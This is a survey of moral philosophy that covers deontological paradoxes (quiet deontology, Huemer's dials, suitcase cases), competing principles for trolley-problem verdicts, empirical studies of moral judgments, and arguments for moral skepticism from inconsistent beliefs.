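The quiet view is consistent, as a simple model shows. Suppose that, for Protagonist, a killing he commits counts as much as ten killings by others. For him, Five Killings has a badness of 5, One Killing to Prevent Five has a badness of 10, and both outcomes with six deaths have a badness of 15. So he should let the five die, but once he has killed, he can still care a great deal about whether the rescue succeeds. Premise 4 fails from his point of view, because an extra murder that he commits counts for more than an ordinary one. For a bystander, every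 killing counts the same. One Killing to Prevent Five has a badness of 1 for her and Five Killings has a badness of 5, so she should hope that Protagonist kills the one.

Most deontologists seem happy with this. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell reports that all but two of those who gave him feedback on the paper ended up holding the quiet view. One journal rejected the paper as "uninteresting" on the grounds that every contemporary deontologist already held that view.

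Chappell thinks quiet deontologists underestimate the drawbacks of their position. He imagines a trolley that will kill five people unless a robot pushes a man in front of it. The robot follows the onlookers' majority vote. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the others are quiet deontologists. The deontologists may be unwilling to vote for pushing, but they have no reason to vote against it, because they hope the robot will push. So they should abstain and let the utilitarian win. Chappell applies the same reasoning to public policy. Deontologists who think a kidney market would be wrong but would save lives should hope legislators permit it and should stop arguing against it. They can reply that violating rights seldom turns out for the best in practice, so arguing against such violations does good. Chappell accepts that this reply is coherent, but he thinks few deontologists check whether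 it is true of the policies they oppose.

One reader of the draft objected that we are often glad that someone did wrong. In the reader's example, two teenagers recklessly throw a rock around and injure a woman's knee. She has to rest instead of gathering food near some bats, so she doesn't catch a virus that would have killed all 150 members of her tribe. Chappell answers that nobody could have foreseen this, whereas Protagonist knows what his killing would achieve. He also asks why Protagonist should avoid an act that everyone else rightly wants him to perform.

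Presumably the answer is that the victim has a claim against Protagonist, who would kill her, and no claim against a bystander who merely hopes the killing happens. But some bystanders could also intervene. Suppose a nurse sees a surgeon about to cut up a healthy patient to save five others, and could stop him by calling out. On the quiet view, the constraint gives the nurse no reason to call out, and the five lives give her a strong reason to keep silent. Many people would find that intolerable. A quiet deontologist could add a separate duty to protect people from attack, but the nurse would then have a duty to prevent what she rightly hopes will happen.

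### Two wrongs that help everyone

Huemer's own paradox is about the acts themselves and doesn't depend on what bystanders should want. He argues against Weak Deontology, his name for the claim that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they produce a greater but comparable benefit for others. Almost all deontologists accept this claim, including those who would allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe.

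In Huemer's example, Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are suffering unjust torture by electric current. She can't stop it, but she can adjust it with two dials. The first raises A's current and lowers B's by twice as much. The second raises B's current and lowers A's by twice as much. If both prisoners start at a pain level of 3, turning one dial and then the other has these effects:

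| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After the second dial | 2 | 2 |

Turning either dial makes one prisoner worse off by 1 and the other better off by 2. Turning the first dial seems to be just what deontologists forbid, because Mary inflicts more pain on A only to help B, and A has neither done anything to deserve it nor agreed to it. Turning the second dial seems wrong for the same reasons, whether or not she has turned the first. Yet turning both leaves each prisoner better off by 1. If a single dial had that effect, Mary surely ought to turn it.

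The contradiction needs one more principle: if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another *given that* you do the first, then it is wrong to do both. Without the words "given that", the principle would wrongly forbid a bomb disposal expert from cutting two wires that have to be cut at the same moment. It would be wrong to cut only one of them, but given that he is cutting the red wire, he ought to cut the blue one too. Mary's case is different because turning the second dial still hurts B for A's sake after she has turned the first.

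Huemer argues that calling the two turns a single act doesn't help, because whether behaviour is permissible can't depend on how we count acts. He compares this to Galileo's argument against Aristotle's theory that heavier bodies fall faster. If we tie a musket ball to a cannonball, the theory implies that the pair falls faster than the cannonball alone if we count them as one object, but slower if we count them as two, because the musket ball holds the cannonball back.

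Consent may solve the problem if each prisoner accepts his extra pain on condition that Mary turns the other dial too, but he might refuse without being unreasonable. If a mugger is going to either shoot you or punch you on the nose, you prefer the punch, but you don't consent to it. If both prisoners take this attitude, each will agree only to Mary turning the dial that helps him. If Mary needs their consent, she then mustn't turn either dial, although both prisoners would rather she turned both than neither.

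The best premise to reject is that turning the second dial is wrong even after Mary has turned the first. A deontologist can say that the prohibition protects people from ending up worse off for the sake of others, and that Mary's plan as a whole makes nobody worse off. A surgeon's first incision also hurts the patient, but we judge it as part of the operation. Huemer considers a similar exception, for sets of acts that together benefit everyone, and calls it ad hoc. The comparison with surgery suggests that the exception isn't entirely ad hoc, but Huemer's further cases show its drawbacks.

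In one of them, Mary finds A at 4 and B at 1, with only the second dial available, and she can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first. If the exception covers only a person's own plans, she has to find out who did before she may touch the second dial, even though the prisoners are in the same situation either way. In another, Mary turns the first dial and quits her job. Ten years later, she finds the same two prisoners on similar machines in a different prison and turns only the second dial. Both acts seem wrong, and Huemer asks why it should matter whether ten years or one second passes between them.

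A deontologist can answer that it matters whether Mary meant to turn both dials from the start. Whether she may hurt B then depends on what she was planning a moment ago, even though that plan has nothing to do with B. This is strange, but much easier to accept than leaving both prisoners in more pain. A consequentialist avoids this difficulty by judging each turn right on its own. Huemer admits that consequentialism is uncomfortable too, because it permits cutting up the healthy patient. He adds that every ethical theory may have strongly counterintuitive results.

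### Absolute prohibitions and uncertainty

Some deontologists think that the prohibition on killing the innocent has no exceptions. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) says that perhaps the most common objection to such prohibitions is that they allow a catastrophe whenever only a violation would prevent it. Some absolutists accept this implication. But *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) describes another problem they face, which doesn't depend on catastrophes. In Jackson and Smith's case, two permissible acts combine into a wrong one, which is the reverse of Mary's case, where two apparently wrong acts combine into a permissible one.

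A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. If he means to kill them, shooting him is a legitimate way to defend them. If he is innocent, an absolutist thinks shooting him is wrong, however many people will die. You don't know whether he is innocent. If the slightest chance of innocence made shooting wrong, it would always be wrong, even for police facing a gunman, because nobody is ever completely certain. So the absolutist has to say how likely innocence must be before shooting is wrong.

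Suppose you may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 per cent. Two skiers are on different slopes, each above a different group of ten people. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot either one. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 - 0.96², or 7.84 per cent. This is above the limit, so it is wrong to shoot both.

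An absolutist should reject the premise that the limit applies to the two shootings together. They can say that the prohibition protects each person separately, and that neither skier can complain about the risk to the other. This reply is harder to accept when there are more skiers. If you shot 100 of them, you would be about 98 per cent certain to kill at least one innocent person, and you would kill four innocent people on average. You would also save a thousand people, so this may well be the right thing to do. But it is odd for somebody to permit it if they think that no number of lives could justify killing one innocent person.

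The limit causes trouble even with one skier. You may shoot him to save ten people if the probability is 4.9 per cent, but not to save a million if it is 5.1 per cent. This resembles the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe, because a slight change in probability outweighs any gain. If the limit rises with the number of lives at stake but stops short of certainty, the same problem recurs at a higher probability. If it rises all the way to certainty, the prohibition is absolute only in cases that never occur.

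A moderate deontologist doesn't need a limit. If killing an innocent person counts as much as letting 100 people die, then a 4 per cent chance of killing one counts as four deaths, fewer than the ten you would prevent. Two such chances count as eight deaths, fewer than twenty, so you may shoot both skiers. But this view would also permit killing someone you know to be innocent to save 101 others.

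### People in suitcases

Moderation doesn't help against an argument in Kacper Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases*, which involves uncertainty about who the victim will be. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, an online essay by a firm opponent of deontology, sets out the argument in detail. A trolley is heading for two people, and a third is on a footbridge above the track. Pushing the third person off would kill them, but their body would stop the trolley. Deontologists usually think pushing them is wrong.

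Now suppose all three people, A, B and C, are in suitcases, so that nobody knows who is where. If you do nothing, the two on the track die, and each person's chance of survival is 1/3. If you push the suitcase off the footbridge, only its occupant dies, and each person's chance is 2/3, so all three would want you to push.

Deontologists disagree about what to do. Those who would push think that a constraint may be broken when breaking it is in everyone's interest, given what is known. The essay calls this ex-ante deontology. The view has a problem when you will learn more later. Suppose the suitcase is so heavy that it takes an hour to push it off the footbridge, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. Pushing is in everyone's interest at the start. But once you can see your victim, pushing is no longer in that person's interest, so you have to stop, having badly frightened them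 and helped nobody.

Looking ahead and not beginning seems sensible, but in a different case looking ahead leads to a worse result. You can pull a lever to drop the suitcase from the footbridge, either at noon or at one o'clock, and by one o'clock everyone will have looked out. If you pull it at noon, the survivors have to listen to an extra hour of agonised screaming. It would be better to wait, but you know you won't be willing to pull the lever once you can see whom it will kill, so you pull it at noon.

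The best option for ex-ante deontologists is to reject the assumption that only people's present prospects matter. They can then decide at noon to pull the lever at one o'clock, and stick to the plan. But whether you may kill a person you can see would then depend on what you could have foreseen earlier. Kowalczyk imagines that in 1990 you predicted that you would face the footbridge case in 2020, with A, B and C all in plain view. It is hard to believe that it matters whether you also predicted who would be where. Kowalczyk also argues that if you committed yourself today to killing whenever that would save more people, everyone's prospects would improve. If such plans count, little of the constraint against killing remains.

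One might count only plans that the people concerned have actually agreed to, since most of us think past promises matter. But most of us also think someone who has agreed to die is allowed to change their mind, as the person on the footbridge very probably would.

It is also unclear how much you have to know about your victim before pushing becomes wrong. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Caspar Hare (2016) imagines a red, fleshy ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase. There seems to be no point between glimpsing an ear and seeing a whole face at which pushing could become wrong. Ex-ante deontologists would also have a reason to avoid finding out who the victim is. If they could avoid seeing who was in the suitcase only by poking their own eyes out, their view would give them some reason to do it.

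Other deontologists would refuse to push even when everyone is in a suitcase. The essay objects with a case in which a doctor has ten unconscious patients, nine of whom have a fatal disease. A medicine will cure those nine but kill the tenth, and she can't tell which patient that is. Surely she should give it to all of them. This case is not much of a problem for these deontologists, because the tenth patient's death does nothing to cure the others, whereas the person on the footbridge saves the others by being in the trolley's way.

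Hare's argument is harder to answer. He breaks the push down into acts that each affect only one person. A second track runs beside the first, with its own trolley and footbridge, and three suitcases full of sand in the same positions. Button *a* swaps A's suitcase with the matching suitcase of sand, and drops whatever is on the second footbridge in front of the second trolley. This raises A's chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3 and makes no difference to B or C. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. Pressing any one of them is surely fine. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the suitcase off the original footbridge.

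Someone who refuses to push can deny that we should judge each press on its own. When you move A alone, there is only sand on the second track, so A's death wouldn't save anyone. When you move all three, whoever is on the footbridge dies in place of the other two. Deontologists object to using one person to save others, and this happens only when you combine the presses.

Kowalczyk shows a problem with this answer using a timer that you can stop at several points. Depending on when you stop it, nobody moves to the second track, or only A does, or A and B do, or all three do. Moving A is better than moving nobody, because it helps A and affects no one else. Moving B as well is better still, and moving C too is even better. But moving all three amounts to pushing, so it would be better to stop the timer at the start, when nobody has moved. That gives the survivor a mild trauma, which you would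 avoid by never stopping the timer. Nobody moves in that case either, so the ranking is circular.

To break the circle, a deontologist must at some point refuse to double a person's chance of survival, even though doubling it would make nobody else worse off. If any use of one person to save another is wrong, the refusal must come as soon as A has moved, because there are then two people on the second track and one might die in place of the other. B and C would have to stay behind because of a rule that is supposed to protect people like them. Kowalczyk concludes that it is deontology that "does not take individual people seriously".

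He also has a case with no uncertainty. All three people are in full view, and they keep changing places. A is on the footbridge first, then B, then C, then A again. Each time, you can either push the person on the footbridge onto the track or leave, which stops the shuffling.

| Option | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Wait until A is back on the footbridge | B and C |
| Push C | C |
| Leave while C is on the footbridge | A and B |
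| Push B | B |
| Leave while B is on the footbridge | A and C |
| Push A | A |
| Leave at the very start | B and C, and A is mildly traumatised |

Each option in the table seems worse than the next. Pushing C is better than waiting, because C dies either way and pushing saves B. Leaving while C is on the footbridge is better than pushing C, because of the constraint. Pushing B is better still, because B dies either way and pushing saves A. The pattern continues to the last option, leaving at the very start. But that is worse than waiting, because the same people die and A suffers a trauma for nothing, so every option seems worse than some other option.

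Deontologists have a fairly good answer here. If you could only wait or push C, pushing would leave C no worse off. But you can also leave while C is on the footbridge, and C will then live, so C has a complaint against being pushed. The same goes for A and B. All three pushes are therefore wrong, and so is leaving at the start, while the other three options are permissible. These verdicts are consistent, but to reach them a deontologist has to reject the principle that an option is wrong whenever another is better for someone and worse for nobody, at least where the other option involves killing. The drawback is that it is permissible to wait and let both B and C die, even though you could have saved B by pushing C, who dies anyway.

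## Does any principle fit the verdicts on trolley cases?

Anyone who believes in constraints has to say where they apply. Most deontologists forbid killing one person to save five in some cases and allow it in others, and for almost sixty years philosophers have looked for the principle behind the difference. One philosopher proposes a principle that fits the usual verdicts, then another invents a case where it fails. Most of the cases involve runaway trolleys, because philosophers can easily change one detail of the track and keep everything else the same.

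### Intending a death and foreseeing it

Foot (1967) compares two cases in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can't stop it, but he can steer it from a narrow track where five men are working onto another where one man is working. Hardly anyone doubts that he should steer towards the one. In the second, which is like Nozick's angry mob, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge punishes someone for a crime, and he can save them only by framing an innocent man. Most people are appalled by the idea of framing him. Foot adds that it would still horrify us if a private citizen killed the man and passed him off as the criminal, so the corruption of the court can't fully explain our reaction.

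Catholic moralists explain such contrasts with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that we may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend, either as an end or as a means. The driver foresees the death of the man on the track but doesn't intend it, and if the man somehow survived, the driver wouldn't try to kill him. The judge intends his victim's death as a means, so if the hanging failed he would have to kill him another way.

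Foot had once found the doctrine of double effect convincing. One difficulty with it is saying what counts as intended. In one example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the cavers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. The water is rising. They might claim that they intend only to blow him out of the hole and merely foresee his death. Nobody would accept that, but it is hard to say how close a harm must be to our aim before we count as intending it. In another version, the man's head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing. The doctrine still forbids using the dynamite, and Foot thought most reasonable people would disagree.

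Another of her cases is a stronger objection to the doctrine. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. His death would not help save the five, so the doctrine gives us no reason to treat him differently from the man on the track. Yet making the gas seems clearly wrong.

In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) describes a driver who turns his trolley away from five people only because his enemy is on the other track and he wants that man dead. The driver's motive is vile, but he is still permitted to turn the trolley. Perhaps, then, intentions matter more to what we think of a person than to what that person is permitted to do.

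### Killing and letting die

Foot proposed that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. The judge and the hospital would kill one person to help five others, while refusing would only let the five die, so they should refuse. When a doctor has to choose between one patient who needs all of a scarce drug and five who each need a fifth of it, neither choice injures anyone, so he should save the five. Elizabeth Anscombe disputed this last verdict in the same issue of the journal, arguing that if the doctor gives the whole dose to the one patient, none of the five can claim that he owed it to them.

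*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) tests Foot's principle on the case of a surgeon with five dying patients. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and the man declines. Everyone Thomson had asked thought it would be impermissible for the surgeon to cut him up. Foot's principle implies the same, because a surgeon who does nothing kills nobody.

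But suppose the trolley's driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. She kills one person if she throws it, but only lets five die if she leaves it alone. Foot's principle puts her in the same position as the surgeon, yet Thomson thought she may throw the switch.

The principle also permits too much. In Thomson's original footbridge case, five people are on the track, and only a heavy man's body can stop the trolley. Nearly everyone says you may not push him. Foot's principle gives this verdict when the person who would push him is a bystander. But Kamm imagines that the trolley's driver can tip the man off the bridge by pressing a button. If the driver doesn't press it, he will kill the five, so Foot's principle implies that he should kill the one instead. Yet tipping the man off seems just as wrong for the driver as for anybody else. Kamm uses a button because some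 people think that only pushing with one's hands is objectionable, which she denies.

### Using people

Thomson concluded that we have to look at how the killing saves the five. The surgeon seems to use the young man, and the person on the footbridge seems to use the heavy man, but the passer-by at the switch doesn't use anybody. Thomson's test is whether you could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand. The surgeon and the person on the footbridge couldn't have, but the passer-by could still have turned the trolley onto the empty side track.

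A small change to the track raises a problem for this idea. Suppose the side track curves round and rejoins the main track on the far side of the five, so that a trolley sent down it would kill them from the other direction if the man on the side track weren't heavy enough to stop it. The passer-by now needs him to be there, because without him turning the trolley wouldn't save the five. Thomson thought the passer-by may still turn it, since a few extra yards of track can't make a major moral difference.

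Someone who thinks it is wrong to use people could reply that the extra track does matter, because it makes a bystander's death the means of saving the five. Thomson admits that some people are less comfortable with the loop than with the ordinary switch. But this reply doesn't explain the gas case, where making the gas is wrong even though nobody uses the sixth patient.

### Redirecting a threat

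Thomson's own proposal sets two conditions, and the passer-by meets both. She saves the five by making what threatens them threaten someone else instead, and the means she uses don't themselves infringe any serious right of that person's. Toppling someone off a bridge fails the second condition because it wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a side track wouldn't wrong the man there if it somehow missed him. The surgeon and hospital cases fail the first condition because they involve creating a new danger rather than redirecting the existing one.

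Here are the verdicts each principle gives, with those that most people reject in bold:

| Case | Usual verdict | Killing is worse than letting die | Don't use people as a means | Thomson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver turns the trolley | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Passer-by turns it | Permissible | **Wrong** | Permissible | Permissible |
| Passer-by turns it onto the loop | Permissible | **Wrong** | **Wrong** | Permissible |
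| Surgeon takes the organs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hospital makes the gas | Wrong | Wrong | **Permissible** | Wrong |
| Passer-by pushes the man | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Thomson has to answer an objection to keep the last verdict. You might make the man fall by wobbling the handrail he is leaning on, and wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights. She replies that your means include everything you have to achieve by wobbling it, including toppling him.

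It is also unclear how serious a right has to be to rule out turning the trolley. Most people would let the passer-by cross the man's land without permission to reach the switch, or borrow his nail file to work it. In another case, the side track has been out of use for ten years, and the mayor has put picnic tables on it and promised hospital patients that no trolley will ever come that way. The mayor is now at the switch, and one patient is having lunch on the track. Thomson thought the mayor plainly may not turn the trolley, and was surprised that some people disagreed.

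She also admits that she can't say why we should be allowed to redirect dangers but not to create them. A principle can match all our verdicts and still leave us wondering why anybody should follow it. That may not matter much if the principle fits our verdicts in every case, but this one doesn't. Kamm imagines that we can't move the trolley but can move the five people, who are sitting on a large turntable. If we swing them to safety, their weight in the new spot will start a rockslide that kills someone. We would be creating a new danger rather than redirecting an existing one, yet this seems as acceptable as throwing the switch.

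### Kamm's refinements

When the trolley turns away from the five, its turning away amounts to their being safe, rather than causing their safety later. Kamm bases a principle on this observation. Roughly, an act that kills one person is permissible if the death results from the greater number being safe, or from an event that itself amounts to their being safe. The act is wrong if the death results directly from something that merely causes their safety, or if we use such a cause to bring about a harm that we need.

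This principle allows the rescue in the turntable case, because the rocks fall as a result of the five being safe. It rules out the rescue in the gas case, and also sending in a second trolley that will knock the first off course but kill somebody on the way. In the footbridge case, the push is only a means of getting the man hit, and the trolley stops because it hits him.

The loop case takes more explaining. Turning the trolley frees the five from the only danger they faced beforehand, but it creates a new danger that the trolley will come round and hit them from behind. The man's body prevents this, so for Kamm his death protects a good that we have already brought about. She contrasts this with a case where a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the turned trolley will hit a man whose body stops the tractor. In that case we need his death to remove a danger the five already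 faced, and turning the trolley seems wrong.

She then finds a counterexample of her own. Suppose the trolley still kills the man on the side track, but the tractor stops because the trolley runs over a switch. His death is now only a side effect, and turning the trolley seems permissible. But when the trolley turns, the tractor is still heading for the five, so the turn doesn't amount to their being safe, and the principle can't account for the case.

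Counting lives also gives the wrong verdict in one of Kamm's cases. A trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it towards one person, or towards a machine of his own that is keeping five other people alive as a favour. Kamm thinks he should sacrifice the machine, although five people will then die instead of one. He was free to switch it off anyway, so the five have no claim to it, whereas the one person has a claim not to be run over. A principle about trolleys therefore has to take account of what people were entitled to before the trolley arrived.

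This work is admirable, but its distinctions become very fine. Kamm thinks a hospital may release a harmless gas that cures five patients even if the gas shifts air currents that then carry deadly germs to a sixth, but it may not release a gas that cures the five and is itself deadly to the sixth. The sixth patient dies in both cases. Kamm suggests that the deeper question is whether we substitute one person for others as the victim of a danger or subordinate that person to them. This would be a real explanation if we could tell substitution from subordination without first consulting our verdicts. As it stands, the principle risks becoming a list of cases and verdicts.

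### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew her verdict that the passer-by may throw the switch, which had caused most of the trouble, and argued that he may not. In *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), Shaver reconstructs and rejects her argument.

Thomson imagines a third track, with the passer-by standing on it. The passer-by can let the five die, turn the trolley onto the workman, or turn it onto herself. Morality doesn't require her to give up her life for five strangers. But Thomson argues that if she isn't willing to do so, she can't decently sacrifice the workman instead, so she must let the five die. Most of us wouldn't sacrifice ourselves if we could, so we shouldn't sacrifice the workman in the ordinary two-track case either. Even somebody who would gladly have died for the five has no right to sacrifice a man who hasn't agreed.

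If Thomson is right, Foot's principle no longer gives the wrong verdict on the passer-by, and Thomson thought this left no trolley problem to solve. Shaver replies with a case involving a smaller sacrifice. Suppose somebody is so selfish that she wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. She is in no position to criticize anyone else for refusing the same sacrifice. But if she can save the five by blackening another person's toenail, she ought to do it, and her bad character doesn't make the act wrong.

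Thomson could answer that we owe strangers a toenail but not our lives. Kamm has a case that avoids this reply. You may put a shield around the five even if you know the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. You may do this without that person's consent, even though you wouldn't have to put the shield up if the trolley were going to bounce towards you. Consent therefore can't settle the matter so easily, and Shaver points out that if it did, Thomson wouldn't have needed the third track.

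Kamm's driver case is also still a problem for Thomson's new view. Thomson still allows a driver to turn his trolley, because otherwise he would unjustly kill five people. The same reason would also justify his tipping a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

These objections seem strong enough to show that Thomson hasn't proved her new verdict, but a deontologist could adopt it without much embarrassment. The view that a passer-by must leave the switch alone is surprising, perhaps even harsh, but it is far less objectionable than the view that surgeons may take organs from people who have come in for a check-up. It matters for McMahan's claim which verdict a principle gets wrong, and a deontologist may lose little by giving up the verdict that the passer-by may turn the trolley.

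### Adding options

Peter Unger also considered cases with more than two choices, and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he describes a trolley heading for six people. You can let it go on, or turn it onto a track where it will kill three. You can send a second trolley into it, killing the two heavy passengers on board. Or you can start the remote-controlled skates of a heavy man, who will roll in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Unger reported that most people find it acceptable to use the skater when they have all four choices, but most reject it when the only alternative is to let the six die.

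This is a problem for every principle discussed so far, because what happens to the skater is the same in both cases. Unger thought the extra options free us from a habit of seeing the skater as unconnected to the trolley, and so reveal what we really value. A critic could say the extra options merely wear down our resistance. Unger relied on informal questioning, so we can't tell from his results which explanation is correct.

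Many deontologists already let an act's permissibility depend on the alternatives. Kamm observes that you may kill a murderer to stop him, but not if you could stop him by shooting him in the leg. This doesn't fit Unger's case very well, because the extra options there would kill more people than using the skater would, and it is odd that the chance to kill three people should make it all right to kill one.

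In another of Unger's cases, a bystander can turn a trolley away from six people and towards either three or one. According to Kamm, Unger argues that a bystander who would turn it towards the three should turn it towards the one instead, even if she is that one. Thomson began from almost the same case and concluded that the bystander should do nothing.

### How steady are the verdicts?

So far, the verdicts that a principle has had to fit have mostly been philosophers' reports of what they and their acquaintances think. Surveys broadly support these reports in the clearest cases. The legal scholar John Mikhail reported that 90 per cent of a varied group thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and 92 per cent thought the organ transplant wrong.

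In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked about 70,000 people in 42 countries about the switch, loop and footbridge cases. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch case, less often in the loop, and least often in the footbridge. An order that holds across so many cultures is unlikely to result from how philosophers are trained. But it casts some doubt on Thomson's remark about the extra track, since the track evidently makes some difference to many people.

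Philosophers are more divided than their examples suggest. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey carried out in 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| | Sacrifice the one | Don't | Other answers |
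|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 63.4 | 13.3 | 23.4 |
| Footbridge | 22.0 | 56.0 | 22.0 |

The principles above are meant to explain why we may turn the trolley but not push the man. The totals allow the share of these philosophers who hold both views to be anywhere from about 19 to 56 per cent. The true figure is probably well above 19 per cent, since most of those who would push presumably also want to turn the trolley. The question was also about what one *ought* to do, so a person who thinks that turning is permissible but optional had no obvious answer to choose. Even so, many experts don't share the combination of verdicts that these principles are meant to explain.

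Their verdicts also depend on which case they hear first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics several moral puzzles, including the switch and the footbridge, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other academics'. It even affected how many philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect. In a later experiment, they made some participants wait and think about different versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effect, which was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on that issue.

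This is troubling because it suggests that people's principles, as well as their verdicts, may depend partly on the order in which they met the examples. Some verdicts may still be more stable than others. The order in which we consider two cases could easily change our minds about the switch and leave us just as sure about the surgeon.

### Compromises in wartime

The usual trolley cases allow only two answers, so they can't show whether somebody is weighing two values or switching between them. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, used a dilemma that also allows intermediate answers. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If A bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers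 will die. A can also kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. All the soldiers are conscripts, and B's rulers started the war against the will of its civilians.

Each participant judged 21 versions, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and how many of them each civilian death would save. Many chose a compromise, such as killing 2 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers. This counts against a suggestion by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene that the mind treats the feeling that we mustn't harm bystanders as an absolute demand and can't weigh it against the number of lives saved.

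The researchers also checked whether a person's answers could all come from one consistent ranking, using a standard test from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences. Suppose, for example, that somebody faced with the choice above spares 2 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, although she could have spared 3 million and saved 1.5 million. In another version, 3.5 million civilians and 10.5 million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian death saves three soldiers. This time she spares 3 million civilians and saves 1.5 million soldiers, the result she turned down before. Yet she could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 4.5 million soldiers, which is better than her earlier choice, so no single ranking fits both answers and she fails the test. Guzmán and colleagues found that people's judgments satisfied the test, even though each person had 21 chances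 to fail it.

Greene replied that his theory, in which emotion and reasoning compete to determine our moral judgments, had never denied that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that this missed their main point, since his theory doesn't explain why the compromises should be so consistent. They were debating how to interpret the results, but it would be more useful to know whether other researchers get the same results with other dilemmas.

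If the finding holds up, it supports moderate deontologists, because it suggests that ordinary people treat the prohibition on killing bystanders as a weighty consideration and weigh it consistently against other considerations. But it doesn't solve the trolley problem. The 21 versions differed only in their numbers, while the switch, the loop and the footbridge have the same numbers and differ in how the one person dies. Somebody could answer all 21 consistently and still be unable to say why turning a trolley is better than pushing a man.

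Perhaps no short principle could explain the usual verdicts. If several things matter at once, such as who is already in danger, what rights people have and how the harm comes about, the right account might be a long formula with weights in it, which fifty years of looking for a single sentence would have missed. The verdicts don't contradict each other, since turning the trolley could be permissible and pushing the man wrong. A contradiction requires further premises, for instance that the loop case is morally just like the switch and also just like the footbridge, and anyone may deny one of those. The trolley literature is much weaker evidence than Arrhenius's theorem that every moral theory must go wrong somewhere, because it shows only that the principles tried so far have failed, while the theorem rules out even rankings that nobody has thought of.

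## Does the failure of every theory discredit morality itself?

McMahan went further than saying that every complete and coherent moral theory may be intolerable. He thought the puzzles about creating people were the greatest challenge to realism in ethics, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. He considered them more serious than the usual philosophical arguments, such as the argument that objective values would be very strange. But Arrhenius's theorems are about populations, and any conclusion about morality as a whole requires a further argument.

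Arrhenius sketches a skeptical argument at the end of his 2011 paper. At least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and a justified theory has to be consistent, so it seems that no moral theory can be justified. The conclusion doesn't follow as the argument stands. If I believe five things that can't all be true, I can give up one of them, and the other four may belong to a consistent, justified theory.

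Moberger quotes a more careful version of this argument from Arrhenius's book on population ethics. On this version, the beliefs behind the theorems have been scrutinized as thoroughly as anyone could ask. If judgments formed under such good conditions are unreliable, we should also doubt those formed under worse conditions, as nearly all moral judgments are. Arrhenius doesn't endorse it. In *Précis Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2017), he says the theorems may lead people to nihilism, on which we would do nothing wrong by wasting the earth's resources and leaving our descendants in misery. He finds that very hard to accept and calls nihilism "only one of many possible conclusions".

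Sceptics about morality usually appeal to moral disagreement, or to the evolutionary and social causes of our moral beliefs. The argument from inconsistency would work even if everyone agreed and nobody knew where their beliefs came from. Christopher Cowie's *A New Case for Moral Skepticism*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, uses this argument to defend scepticism about all judgments of better and worse, and extends that scepticism only tentatively to the rest of morality.

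### Sums and lottery tickets

Moberger asks when a contradiction among our beliefs should make us distrust our judgment in general. If somebody proved that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, at least one of these would be false, and we would presumably stop trusting our sense of what is obvious in arithmetic.

In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is extremely plausible of each ticket that it will lose. These claims can't all be true, because one ticket will win. Yet nobody concludes that we are bad at judging whether tickets will lose, since someone who says that every ticket will lose is wrong about only one in a trillion.

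According to Moberger, the lottery differs from arithmetic because we know from the start that our reasons for each claim about the lottery are inconclusive, and we understand how one of the claims will turn out false. We take our reasons for believing that 2 + 2 = 4 to be conclusive, so if it turned out false we would have no idea what had gone wrong. The number of claims doesn't explain the difference, because a contradiction somewhere in the series from 1 + 1 = 2 up to 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 would alarm us just as much as one between two sums.

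A contradiction therefore threatens our judgment in general only if the conflicting beliefs have survived scrutiny, are equally convincing, and seem conclusively established. If one belief were less convincing and rested on separate grounds, we could drop it and keep the rest.

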